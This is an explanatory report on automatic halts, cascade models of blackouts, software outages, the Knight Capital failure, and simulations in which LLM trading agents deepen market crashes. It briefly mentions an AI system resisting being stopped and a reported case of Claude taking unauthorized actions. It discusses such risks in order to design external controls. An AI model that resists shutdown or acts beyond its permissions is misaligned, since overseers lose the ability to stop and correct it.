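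Cloudflare announced in spring 2026 that the plan was complete. Most of its internal settings changes now go out in stages and roll back automatically if something goes wrong. If a machine can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one, and if there is no old one, it lets traffic through without the check. Cloudflare has also split some services into separate copies for different groups of customers, and changes reach customers on the free plan first. It says a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible, since each repair addresses a specific step in that failure, but it is the company's own judgement about a fault it already understands.

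### A defect that waited three months

Microsoft's outage of November 2026 was a harder test of gradual release. From 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, many customers could not reach their email, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). The cause was a defect in a software change that Microsoft had begun to release in July. Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, reports that the change had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft had missed the defect in laboratory tests because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines.

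Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that the defect made gateway servers, which pass traffic to the email service, stop responding under heavy load. The load was high that day because planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North America was at its busiest hours. When a server failed, the service automatically sent its traffic to the others. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that capacity was down 14% before the failure and that over 80% of the affected servers eventually stopped responding.

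A simplified example shows how such a combination can be dangerous when its parts are not. Suppose 100 servers run at 60% of their capacity, and a hidden defect freezes any server that reaches 80%. Removing 14 servers raises the load on the rest to 70%. Increasing traffic by a sixth, with all 100 servers running, also raises the load to 70%. Both together raise it to 81%, and servers begin to freeze. Each frozen server's traffic moves to the others and pushes them further past the limit, much as the load from each disconnected power line did to other lines in Ohio in 2003.

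If each server in the example rejected any work above 75% of its capacity, the service would turn away about 8% of requests and keep running. This works only because 75% is below the load at which the defect appears, and in a real case nobody would know what that load is. Still, rejecting work early gives a service some protection against defects its operator hasn't found.

The same overload also delayed recovery. Servers that came back "were immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic and became unresponsive again", Microsoft's Charles Lamanna wrote, as quoted in ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). AWS and Google had the same problem the year before, and both ended it by limiting how much work could resume at a time.

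Releasing updates more carefully may soon become harder. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that AI models found thousands of software vulnerabilities within a few months, so companies have to install fixes more often and with less preparation. US intelligence director Jay Clayton ruled out cyberattacks as the cause of that week's outages at Microsoft and several other organisations, and attributed them to the much larger number of fixes. Companies have good reason to hurry, because a release that takes a month leaves the last customers exposed to attackers for a month, but even a month would not have been long enough to reveal Microsoft's defect.

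## Does stopping small failures make large ones rarer or more common?

In computer models of power grids, some safeguards against small blackouts make large ones more common. This happens when engineers strengthen only the lines that fail, because a safeguard that prevents small failures then also prevents those upgrades. There is little direct evidence that real grids behave this way, partly because large blackouts are rare.

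A small failure often works as a warning. When a power line fails on a hot afternoon, the grid company has a reason to strengthen it. If a safeguard deals with the overload and no customer notices, the company can put off the expense while demand keeps growing. It may even send more power through the line because the safeguard is there. Similarly, for much of the 20th century, fire services commonly put out small forest fires, which let vegetation build up and raised the risk of large ones.

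### A model grid that is always catching up

Benjamin Carreras, Vickie Lynch, David Newman and Ian Dobson studied this problem with a blackout model called OPA, after the initials of the institutions that developed it. OPA simulates many years of operation, and the grid changes in response to its own failures. In the version that Carreras, Newman and Dobson describe in *Does size matter?* (2014), it works roughly like this:

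1. Demand rises by 0.005% a day, or about 1.8% a year, with random fluctuations.
2. Each component has a 1-in-4,000 chance of failing by accident on any day.
3. A program adjusts the generators to supply everyone without overloading the lines, and it disconnects customers only if it has to.
4. Each line that is still overloaded fails with a set probability, p₁. The program then adjusts the generators again, and this repeats until no more lines fail.
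5. After a blackout, engineers raise the limits of the lines involved by 7%. They also add generators when spare generating capacity gets too low.

Rising demand uses up the lines' spare capacity, and engineers restore it after blackouts. At this rate of growth, a 7% upgrade to a line is used up in a little under four years. The grid settles where the two effects balance, and in the model's large grids, blackout sizes then have a heavy tail. Physicists call this self-organised criticality, because the system drifts by itself to a point where a small disturbance can set off a cascade of any size.

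Newman, Carreras and colleagues used such a simulation to test safeguards in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*. In one test, operators could always deal with a few overloaded lines, so lines began to fail only when many were overloaded at once. Blackouts with few failed lines became rarer, but those with many became more common.

The upgrade rule explains why. A line that operators keep rescuing never fails, so engineers never strengthen it. After ten years, demand is 20% higher and the line's limit is the same. Many other lines are in the same position, so when operators finally face more overloads than they can handle, the failures spread widely.

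Making each overloaded line less likely to fail seems better. In the 2014 study, a lower p₁ let a grid grow larger before the risk of big blackouts outweighed the benefits of size. One way to lower p₁ in a real grid would be to correct relay settings like those that disconnected overloaded lines in Ohio in 2003. This helps at every step of a cascade, whereas operators become unable to help just as a cascade becomes large.

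### Starting small cascades on purpose

If preventing small failures can be harmful, it might help to cause some deliberately. Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, tested this with a sandpile model, in which grains of sand stand for load. Their network has a million nodes, each with three neighbours. A node can hold two grains. When it gets a third, it topples and sends one grain to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. Each grain that moves has a 5% chance of disappearing.

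New grains arrive one at a time, and the controller can influence only where they land. One strategy is to aim for full nodes, so that 99% of new grains start a cascade. The opposite strategy is to avoid full nodes, so that only 5% do. The model's formulas give these averages:

| | Avoiding cascades | Triggering cascades |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new grains that start a cascade | 5% | 99% |
| Mean topplings per new grain | 6.7 | 6.7 |
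| Mean topplings per cascade | 133 | 6.7 |
| Propagation rate, λ | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The second row is the same for both strategies because sand has to leave as fast as it arrives. Each toppling moves three grains and loses 0.15 of a grain on average, so it takes 6.7 topplings to remove one grain. The controller can choose between many small cascades and a few huge ones but cannot reduce the total number of topplings.

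The better policy therefore depends on how damage grows with cascade size. If a cascade of 1,000 topplings does exactly 100 times as much damage as one of ten, the total damage is the same either way, and the best policy is to have as many quiet days as possible. If large cascades do disproportionately more damage, it is better to trigger some small ones. In Noël and colleagues' examples, the best rate was between the extremes.

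The strategy works because a small cascade removes load that could have fed a larger one. Controlled fires and deliberately triggered avalanches work the same way. But demand returns after a deliberate blackout, so the blackout would help only if it led someone to strengthen the grid. Markets may be more like the sandpile than the grid. A modest fall in prices can make investors reduce their debts before a larger fall forces them to, and a rule that prevented modest falls might let those debts build up.

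### How many links between two networks?

In the earlier example of ten separate groups, cutting the links did no harm because no group needed help from another. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied the case where neighbours can help. They simulated two sandpile networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three neighbours in its own network and a probability p of having one in the other. They then dropped two million grains and counted the cascades that toppled more than half of one network.

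As p rose from almost zero to about 0.075 (around 150 links), these large cascades became about 70% rarer because the links carried load into the other network, which usually absorbed it. With more links, large cascades became more common again, because load came back more easily and more cascades spread from one network to the other.

The best number of links depends on which accidents people want to avoid. Small cascades were rarest when the networks were completely separate. The largest cascades across both networks together grew slightly as links were added, mostly because the links allowed the nodes to hold more load. When Brummitt and colleagues rewired existing links to cross between the networks, without adding capacity, the largest combined cascades hardly grew.

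The best number of links may also differ between two networks. The network whose nodes had three internal neighbours did best at a p of about 0.05, while the one whose nodes had four did best at about 0.3. If the owner of the stronger network decides, the weaker one ends up with far more links than is safe for it.

Brummitt and colleagues also ran the sandpile model on the layouts of two neighbouring grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes. The real grids had eight links between them. Large cascades within a single grid were less severe with eight links than with none, and less severe still with 16.

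Two incidents from 2021 suggest that links between grids can help, though they cannot confirm how many links are best. Ember's *55% of Europe’s power system risks blackouts without improved grid interconnection* notes that power from neighbouring countries quickly steadied Poland's grid after a substation error. Texas, which had only small links to other grids, had to make far deeper power cuts than the neighbouring Southwest Power Pool.

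### Can a grid be too large?

Carreras, Newman and Dobson used the OPA model to compare one grid of 1,600 nodes with 16 separate grids of 100, and repeated the comparison with fewer total nodes. The separate grids had more blackouts, because each had fewer sources of power when local demand jumped. The average blackout cut off about the same share of total demand in both systems. But the single grid's blackout sizes had a heavy tail, and very large losses were much rarer among the separate grids.

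To weigh these against each other, Carreras and colleagues assumed that a blackout's cost grows with the square of its size, because they expected larger blackouts also to last longer. A blackout ten times as large would then cost 100 times as much. On this measure, the best size for a grid depends heavily on p₁, the chance that an overloaded line fails.

| Chance that an overloaded line fails (p₁) | Best grid size, in nodes |
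|---|---|
| 7.5% | 230 |
| 3.7% | 332 |
| 2.8% | 449 |
| 1.8% | 656 |
| 0.9% | 1,895 |

Newman gave a narrower range for the best grid size, 500 to 700 nodes, in Nextgov's *How the U.S. Power Grid Is Like a Big Pile of Sand* (2014). The western US grid has more than 16,000 nodes. According to the table, Newman's range applies only if p₁ is around 2%, and halving p₁ could more than double the best size.

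The result depends even more on the assumption that cost rises with the square of a blackout's size. If cost rose in proportion to size, the single large grid would do better at every size in the study, since it has fewer blackouts and they are no worse on average. In practice, though, larger blackouts don't reliably last longer. The European disturbance of 2006 affected far more people than the Texas cuts of 2021 but ended much sooner. A case for splitting grids therefore needs evidence that very large blackouts cost disproportionately more, for instance because neighbouring areas can't send help.

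Direct-current links may offer most of the benefits of both arrangements, because operators can control how much power flows through them. *Reducing blackout risk by segmenting European power grid with HVDC lines* (Gomila, Carreras and colleagues, 2025) simulated two ways of dividing the continental European grid with such links, at the Pyrenees or roughly halfway between east and west. During a cascade, the model adjusts the flow across the boundary so that as few customers as possible lose power. Each division reduced total blackout risk by about 30%, but the Pyrenees division needed far fewer new links.

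### How far to trust the models

These models leave out much of the physics. Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that sandpiles don't follow the laws of electric circuits. OPA is more realistic, but Benedek and Ódor (2025) point out in *The effect of HVDC lines in power-grids via Kuramoto modelling* that it cannot represent reactive power or generators falling out of step. Both were central to the Iberian blackout, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about blackouts of that kind.

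Benedek and Ódor simulated converting 36 cables under the Baltic Sea to direct current, using a 13,478-node model of the European grid that includes the loss of synchrony. The change made cascades smaller and kept the grid better synchronized under some conditions, but made matters worse under others.

The heavy tail may also come from the sizes of cities, according to *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020). When a cascade cuts off part of a grid, the loss depends mainly on the largest city in that part, and a few cities are far larger than the rest. If this is the main reason for the heavy tail, it would exist even in a grid that did not drift towards its limits, and preventing small blackouts would not necessarily make the tail heavier.

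Different models also produce different kinds of tail. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, note that some produce either very small blackouts or very large ones, with little in between. They found that the pattern depends on how much overload a line can tolerate and on the rules for when it fails. The measurements at one North American utility also fit poorly with the idea that the grid operates at the critical point, since λ there stayed below 1 on average, even late in long cascades.

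The upgrade rule may be the weakest part of OPA. In the model, engineers strengthen a line only after it has been involved in a blackout. Real planners also study what would happen if a line failed, and they can reinforce the grid before a blackout occurs. The more they do this, the less a safeguard against small blackouts should raise the risk of large ones.

In *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues tested OPA on a detailed model of the western North American grid. OPA's match with past blackouts is good evidence that it can describe a grid under its existing rules, but much weaker evidence about what a new safeguard would do, because a model could produce the right distribution of blackouts for the wrong reasons.

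*Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) shows that the risk of large failures depends heavily on human choices, even without OPA's upgrade rule. In its simulations, strengthening a few important routes brings the risk of a grid split back to today's level for less than €2.5 billion a year. This works only if operators keep the new capacity in reserve, because using it to trade more electricity removes the safety margin.

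### Looking for the effect in real blackouts

The historical record is too limited to settle the question. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* uses a 19-year North American series that has 435 blackouts in its first 15 years and may be incomplete. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010) cites Hines and colleagues' finding that large US blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to prevent them. This result would be expected from OPA, but it would also occur if the efforts were too weak, or if they worked and growing demand cancelled the gains.

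*Predicting Power Grid Failures Using Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) applies the theory to outages in Texas from 2014 to 2022. It treats a change in the steepness of the tail as a possible warning of large failures. Even if that warning proved reliable, it would not show that preventing small outages had caused the change. The largest event of the period, in February 2021, began with frozen power stations and gas wells rather than with lines gradually running out of spare capacity.

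A proper test would compare similar grids with and without a particular safeguard, and would take a very long time. Suppose a grid has a large blackout once a decade on average, and a safeguard doubles that rate. An analyst who knew the old rate exactly would still need about 90 years of records for a four-in-five chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Pooling data from many grids would help, but the grids would differ in ways besides the safeguard.

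### Keeping the warning

The worry applies most to safeguards that hide small failures. When software retries a failed request or moves traffic away from a frozen server, users may notice nothing and the operator may never look for the fault. Load shedding is less likely to hide a problem, because thousands of people lose power and want to know why. A market-wide halt is just as visible. Both can still encourage people to take more risk.

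An operator can restore the warning by treating each use of a safeguard as a failure that needs a repair. In OPA, engineers would then strengthen the lines that operators had rescued as well as those that failed, so spare capacity would no longer shrink unnoticed. Investigating every case may be impractical where a safeguard acts many times a day, as US price bands do. The operator could instead require a review when the same line, share or program repeatedly triggers the safeguard. The EU's RTS 6 already has a similar rule for trading algorithms that repeat a strategy too often.

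A drop in small failures is also a poor measure of success by itself. In both OPA and the single-network sandpile, a strategy that made small failures rarer also made large ones more common. The whole distribution of accident sizes over many years is a better measure. Because large accidents are too rare to give reliable counts, operators also need to track what makes them possible, such as how close power lines run to their limits, how much investors have borrowed, or how far a service's load exceeds the level from which it can recover by itself. If these figures get worse after a safeguard is introduced, people are probably offsetting its benefit by taking more risk.

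Grid operators may have good reason to run a grid closer to its limits, because this makes electricity cheaper every day. But the company that saves the money pays only part of the cost of a large blackout, so regulators have reason to decide how much of the safety margin it may use.

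## Can a halt work when software acts faster than people?

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes while staff tried to work out what was wrong. Knight lost more than $460 million. An automatic limit could have stopped the software faster than any person, but Knight didn't have one. Simulations with AI traders suggest that a halt can act fast enough to stop such software if it is automatic and works independently of the software.

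### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares already traded and did not check whether the old program would still stop at the right point. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on its order-routing servers but missed one of the eight. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on the old program, so on 1 August the signal started the old program on the eighth server.

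The old program handled 212 customer orders and kept trading after it had filled them. It made 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the companies, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the old program. These could have served as warnings, but Knight had not set them up as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the system that sent orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

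The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning. At that rate, an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the orders in about a second. A person who took five minutes to recognise the problem and disconnect the server would have let about $740 million of positions build up.

Knight's staff took much longer because they tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They made things worse when they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running the old program too. The SEC criticised Knight for giving technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, yet Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of the firm. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access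 rule.

### AI traders in a simulated market

Knight's software repeated one mistake very quickly. Trading agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, decide more slowly, but thousands of them may react to the same event in the same way. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that professional traders think such agents are "a long way off" in their own work. Private investors have adopted them sooner. The US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026 (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*).

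Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents. None of the papers describes a way to stop trading without first waiting for the language model to respond. In TradingAgents, a popular design, one decision took more than 240 seconds even with the fastest settings.

To see what many such agents would do to a market, Wang and Saxena first measured how three models trade: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They showed each model 108 market situations three times each. The model had 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. When there was no news, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if its position was losing money.

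The simulated market has one stock with a true value of $100 and runs for an hour in one-second steps. Ordinary investors buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate when it is above. Each agent starts with 300 shares and decides what to do every 240 seconds, with the agents' turns staggered. It buys or sells with the probabilities measured for one of the three models, and it always sells all its shares at once.

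The main test begins with a crash modelled on the Flash Crash of 2010. An outside seller, not the agents, causes it by selling 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. The price has to fall by about $9.20 before ordinary investors buy that many. Without agents, the simulated price does fall 9.2%, then recovers within minutes. With 400 agents that follow DeepSeek's decisions, it falls 17.3% on average, and with 400 Gemini agents it falls 10.8%. Luna agents make no difference because they don't react to prices alone.

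### Why faster agents made the crash deeper

Faster agents did more damage in the simulation, which suggests that slow decisions were not the problem. When the DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds, the price fell 35.9%.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the 400 agents sell their combined 120,000 shares at an even rate during one decision cycle, while the outside seller is still selling. The price then has to fall until ordinary investors buy from both.

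| Time between decisions | Agents' sales per second | All sales per second | Estimated fall | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 500 | 1,233 | 15% | 17.3% |
| 120 seconds | 1,000 | 1,733 | 22% | 24.6% |
| 60 seconds | 2,000 | 2,733 | 34% | 35.9% |

The agents sell the same number of shares in every row, but buyers have less time to absorb them. The estimates are slightly low, probably because the simulated orders sometimes arrive in bunches. An investor whose agent reacts sooner than the others may well gain, but if all the agents react sooner, the crash gets worse for every investor.

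### A freeze that does not wait for the model

Wang and Saxena then added two automatic controls outside the language model. The first, an order freeze, blocks the agents' orders for ten minutes if the price falls within a minute by more than three times its usual one-minute variation (its standard deviation in calm trading). The second, a set of hard limits, caps each agent at 300 shares and stops it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. Both rely on prices from the broker.

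The table gives the average fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents. In the smaller shock, an outside seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes.

| Controls | Smaller shock | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange price band only | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Hard limits only | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze only | 2.6% | 9.2% |
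| Freeze and hard limits | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze and the limits together also held the crash to 9.2% when the agents decided every 60 seconds. They removed everything the agents had added, but left the original 9.2% because they do not apply to the outside seller. In the branching model, they lower λ but do not cap the size of the first shock.

The simulated price band, modelled on Limit Up-Limit Down, did less. It paused trading about twice in each outside crash and prevented only part of the extra fall. In another test, the agents received a false news report and sold. The band never paused trading in the 300 runs of this test, because the orders arrived over four minutes and the band moved down with the price. The order freeze limited the average fall in these runs to about 1%.

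The comparison probably understates how well the real exchange rule works, though only a little. In the earlier example of a share that fell 8% in four minutes, the real rule caught the fall but a simplified band like this one missed it. A real exchange might therefore have paused some of the 300 runs, but only after a fall of several per cent.

### Stopping an agent or making it sell

The hard limits stop an agent from trading but leave it holding its shares. Many investors instead use a stop-loss, an order to sell once losses reach a set limit. When Wang and Saxena replaced the trading stop with a stop-loss at the same 3%, the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The freeze could not prevent this because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. Even with the freeze switched on, the price collapsed in all 150 runs of the outside crash.

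In the simulated market, one agent's sale of 300 shares lowers the price by about 12 cents in calm conditions. Suppose the stop-loss levels of the 400 agents are spread evenly over a $10 range, or 40 for every dollar. Each sale then sets off about 4.8 more (λ = 4.8), and the cascade runs until nearly every agent has sold. To get λ below 1, the levels would have to be spread over more than $48, almost half the share price. The price impact of a sale also rises up to fivefold as the market becomes more volatile. If the limit instead only stops an agent from trading, an agent that reaches it sells nothing and sets off no other sales.

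Wang and Saxena cut the share's true value by 8% to test the objection that a stopped agent leaves its owner stuck with a falling share. Without controls, the agents' sales pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and the limits, the price finished within 0.1% of the new value.

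This answers the objection for investors who own their shares outright. They have a safe halted state, since holding shares for ten more minutes rarely ruins anyone. Investors who have borrowed may not have one, because if the agent stops and the lender then demands cash, the lender can sell the shares itself and the forced selling resumes. The published account of the simulation describes no lenders, so it provides little evidence about this case.

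### False halts and missed halts

A higher threshold causes fewer false halts but lets more dangerous cascades continue. The experiment measures both effects for 400 agents.

| Fall that triggers the freeze | False halts per calm hour, DeepSeek | False halts per calm hour, Gemini | Extra fall that still gets through in a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.6 | 2.4 | About 1 point |
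| 5 standard deviations | 0.2 | 1.5 | Up to 1.5 points |

Each halt lasts ten minutes, so at the tighter setting the Gemini agents could spend up to 24 minutes of a calm hour unable to trade. The agents cause most of these halts themselves. Judging by the noise in the simulated prices, three standard deviations is a fall of about 15 to 25 cents on a $100 share, so two agents that happen to sell within the same minute can trigger a halt.

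Whether that is too many depends on how much each false halt costs. In the outside crash, the owners of the DeepSeek agents finished 6.9% behind investors who had held their shares. Suppose a share has one such crash a year. US markets are open for about 1,640 hours a year, so the tighter setting would cause about 980 false halts and the looser one about 330. If either setting prevents nearly all of the loss, the tighter one is worth having if a false halt costs less than about $2 on a $30,000 position, and the looser one if it costs less than about $6. With one crash every ten years, these figures drop to about 20 and 60 cents. A ten-minute delay probably costs somebody saving for retirement less than that on most days, but it could easily cost more for a firm that makes its money by always offering to buy and sell.

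The choice of measure can matter more than the threshold. A price fall is an ambiguous signal, but a router that trades far more shares than its customers ordered is faulty, whatever the market is doing. A halt based on comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would therefore almost never be a false alarm. The SEC noted that Knight had no control to make that comparison. This test would not catch the simulated crash, however, because each agent sold only shares it owned and the danger came from their combined sales, which no single agent's records would show.

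*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a rule that caps AI agents' combined trading on a day once it passes a threshold. The agents manage 5% of a market of 20 stocks for their clients, and many automatically cut their holdings when prices become volatile or losses mount. The agents follow formulas, so the simulation does not test a language model's judgement. Kohli measures the size of the falls that the agents themselves cause in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

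| Rule | Reduction in the worst falls | Days on which the cap acts |
|---|---|---|
| Loose cap | 27% | 10.2% |
| Medium cap | 35% | 14.6% |
| Tight cap | 59% | 54.4% |
| Medium cap, with slower trades and varied triggers | 63% | 0.7% |

The tight cap works well but acts on more than half of all days. In the last row, each agent spreads its trades over five days, and the agents cut their holdings at different levels of volatility or loss. This works slightly better than the tight cap, and the cap acts on fewer than two trading days a year. Loosening the links between the agents therefore removed most of the need for halts. Similarly, when Wang and Saxena's agents split each sale into four smaller orders, the outside crash fell from 17.3% to 11.2% without any freeze.

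Spreading clients across more AI providers made no measurable difference in Kohli's simulation, because agents from different providers still cut their holdings using the same formulas. But the simulation runs in one-day steps, so it cannot show whether the same measures would work in a crash that lasts minutes.

### How far the simulations can be trusted

Wang and Saxena varied their set-up in 14 ways. The agents deepened the outside crash by at least 3.5 percentage points every time, and the freeze and limits kept its depth within 1.1 points of that in a market without agents. When the agents worked on different cycles of 60 to 600 seconds, the price fell 13.3% instead of 17.3%. With twice as many ordinary investors, the agents still deepened the crash from 4.6% to 8.6%.

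The result is robust within the model, but the model is simple. It has only one share, and its agents lack the analysts, memory and internal debates of many published designs. It assumes the market depth of a thinly traded share, and in a deeper market it would take more agents to do the same damage. The model's ordinary investors also buy more and more as the price falls, whereas many buyers left during the real Flash Crash. Because buyers in the model always come back, a freeze is bound to look good there, and it might do less in a market where buyers stay away.

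The agents' behaviour is uncertain too. Each probability comes from only nine answers, but allowing for this widens the 17.3% figure only to a range of about 15.8% to 18.1%. The wording of the instructions matters more. Under the standard instructions, Luna never sold on price changes alone. But when the researchers gave the agents a mix of five investor types, including one that follows price trends, 400 Luna agents deepened the outside crash from 9.2% to 12.7%. A regulator therefore could not rely on a single test of a model to show that no agent built on it would worsen a crash.

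Research on trading agents as a whole also has weaknesses. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that let agents trade and measured the results, and found that only 47 stated their assumptions about trading costs.

Central banks have begun their own experiments. *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will compare portfolio managers based on language models with managers that follow fixed rules. According to a BIS poster, the project will examine whether the agents amplify stress and will explore ways to influence their behaviour. The project is meant to produce a proof-of-concept report, but it was still under way at its last update in June 2026. The Bank of England is also running simulations to test whether AI agents would sell together in a crisis, according to Reuters'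 *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

### Who should stop the software, and who should restart it

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that relying on a human to approve everything an agent does "is unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. The evidence supports her view when the decision is whether to stop. Knight's positions passed their limit in about a second, and in the simulations the useful controls acted before most agents had sold. People can still order a halt when they have time, as grid operators did in Texas in 2021. Knight's staff had almost an hour and a half between the first email and the market's opening, which would have been enough time to act, but nobody read the email.

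People are better placed to choose the thresholds, because they can do so in advance, weigh the harm of a false halt and test the options. In *CrashGym*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked an AI model to protect simulated markets from a coming shock by either forcing a borrower to reduce its position or placing a large standing order to buy. When the model could first try both on a copy of the market, its choices were on average 3.8 points worse than the better option, compared with 8.9 points without trials. The study covered 24 markets and did not include halts, and the size of the benefit is uncertain. The copy also behaved almost exactly like the original, which nobody can guarantee for a real market. Still, this is some evidence that trying out a rule beforehand works better than relying on judgement alone.

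The right way to restart depends on what caused the halt. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the freeze ended automatically after ten minutes, which worked because the outside seller had finished by then. At Knight, an automatic restart would have set the faulty program trading again. When the fault may lie in the software itself, somebody should find the cause before switching it back on. The EU's RTS 6 partly ensures this by allowing only a designated member of staff to turn an algorithm back on after it has shut down for repeating a strategy too often. Staff can also make mistakes in the repair, but those mistakes can't cause trades while the program is stopped.

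A market reopening after a halt also needs traders who can find a sensible price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that simulated markets of AI agents settled less reliably on the price that balances supply and demand than markets of people did. The paper did not study reopening auctions, but if agents have the same difficulty there, an exchange may need enough human traders to take part before it can safely reopen.

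## Which of these mechanisms could be used in AI-dependent systems?

Rate limits, gradual release and separation are the easiest of these mechanisms to use with AI, because they can limit damage before anyone notices a problem. A halt for a whole market or network is harder to copy, because most AI-dependent systems have no single number to watch, such as a share index or a grid's frequency, and often nobody has the authority to stop every participant at once.

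### Six conditions

The experience of markets, grids and online services suggests six conditions under which an automatic halt is likely to work elsewhere.

1. There is a measurable warning sign. It has to appear early enough to act on, and it has to look different from an ordinary busy day.

2. The trigger works outside the AI model, like the order freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulation. A model that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge whether it should stop, and a highly capable system might resist being stopped.

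3. The operator controls every important route. An agent that cannot act through one broker or website may be able to use another.

4. There is a safe halted state, and the operator knows how long it stays safe. A patient may not be able to go ten minutes without a drug.

5. The fallbacks do not fail together. Suppose an AI service and its backup are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down for less than an hour a year. If half of the main service's outages have a cause that also stops the backup, both are down for at least 44 hours. Fallbacks can also cause trouble by starting together, as when data centres in Virginia all switched to backup power in 2024.

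6. The restart is orderly. Somebody checks that the cause has gone, and the waiting work returns gradually.

The table applies these conditions to each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Possible use with AI | Conditions it meets most easily | Where it is likely to fail | Status with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Stop every agent in a market | Trigger outside the model | Activity on other routes; no clear warning sign outside finance; a difficult restart | Proposed |
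| Price band | Block orders or payments outside a moving range | Warning sign; trigger outside the model | Goods with no regular market price; slow falls | Simulated for trading agents |
| Load shedding | Drop the least urgent tasks when computing capacity is short | Warning sign; safe halted state for minor tasks | Tasks that somebody ranked wrongly | In use for computing load |
| Islanding | Cut agents off from the internet or from other companies | Trigger outside the model; no warning sign needed if the cut is permanent | Links that nobody knew about; parts that cannot work alone | In use for some AI tests |
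| Rate limit | Cap actions or spending | Trigger outside the model; simple restart; no warning sign needed | Many agents that each stay under the cap | In use |
| Software circuit breaker | Switch to a fallback when an AI service keeps failing | Warning sign; gradual restart | Wrong answers that look normal; a fallback with the same fault | In use for outages |
| Gradual release | Give a new model to a few users first | Safe halted state and fallback, if the old version still runs | Harm that appears slowly or only under heavy use | In use |

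Some of these mechanisms would catch only part of what can go wrong with AI. A software circuit breaker counts errors, so it would cut off an AI service that returned error messages to half its callers. If the service instead gave half of them wrong answers that looked normal, the breaker would not trip.

Gradual release has a similar gap. OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This limits how many people a fault can affect at first, but it reveals the fault only if the partners use the model much as later customers will.

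### Trading agents

Trading agents come closest to meeting all six conditions. Falling prices are a warning sign, brokers and exchanges can block orders without relying on the model, and investors who haven't borrowed can usually wait out a halt.

Market-wide circuit breakers already stop AI agents along with other traders. In the speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden asked whether markets also need guardrails that would limit or stop trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Breeden presented this as a question for research, which the Bank of England's simulations of trading agents may help to answer.

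A new guardrail would be useful only if it acted sooner or more selectively than the existing breakers. For example, an exchange could stop the agents that rely on one faulty model and leave other investors free to buy, but it would have to know which model was behind each order. EU rules require a code for the algorithm that produced an order, but the code doesn't necessarily identify the language model the algorithm used. A selective halt could also make a crash worse if the firms that normally buy in a crash used the same model, because it would stop them from buying, as trading firms' own breakers did in May 2010.

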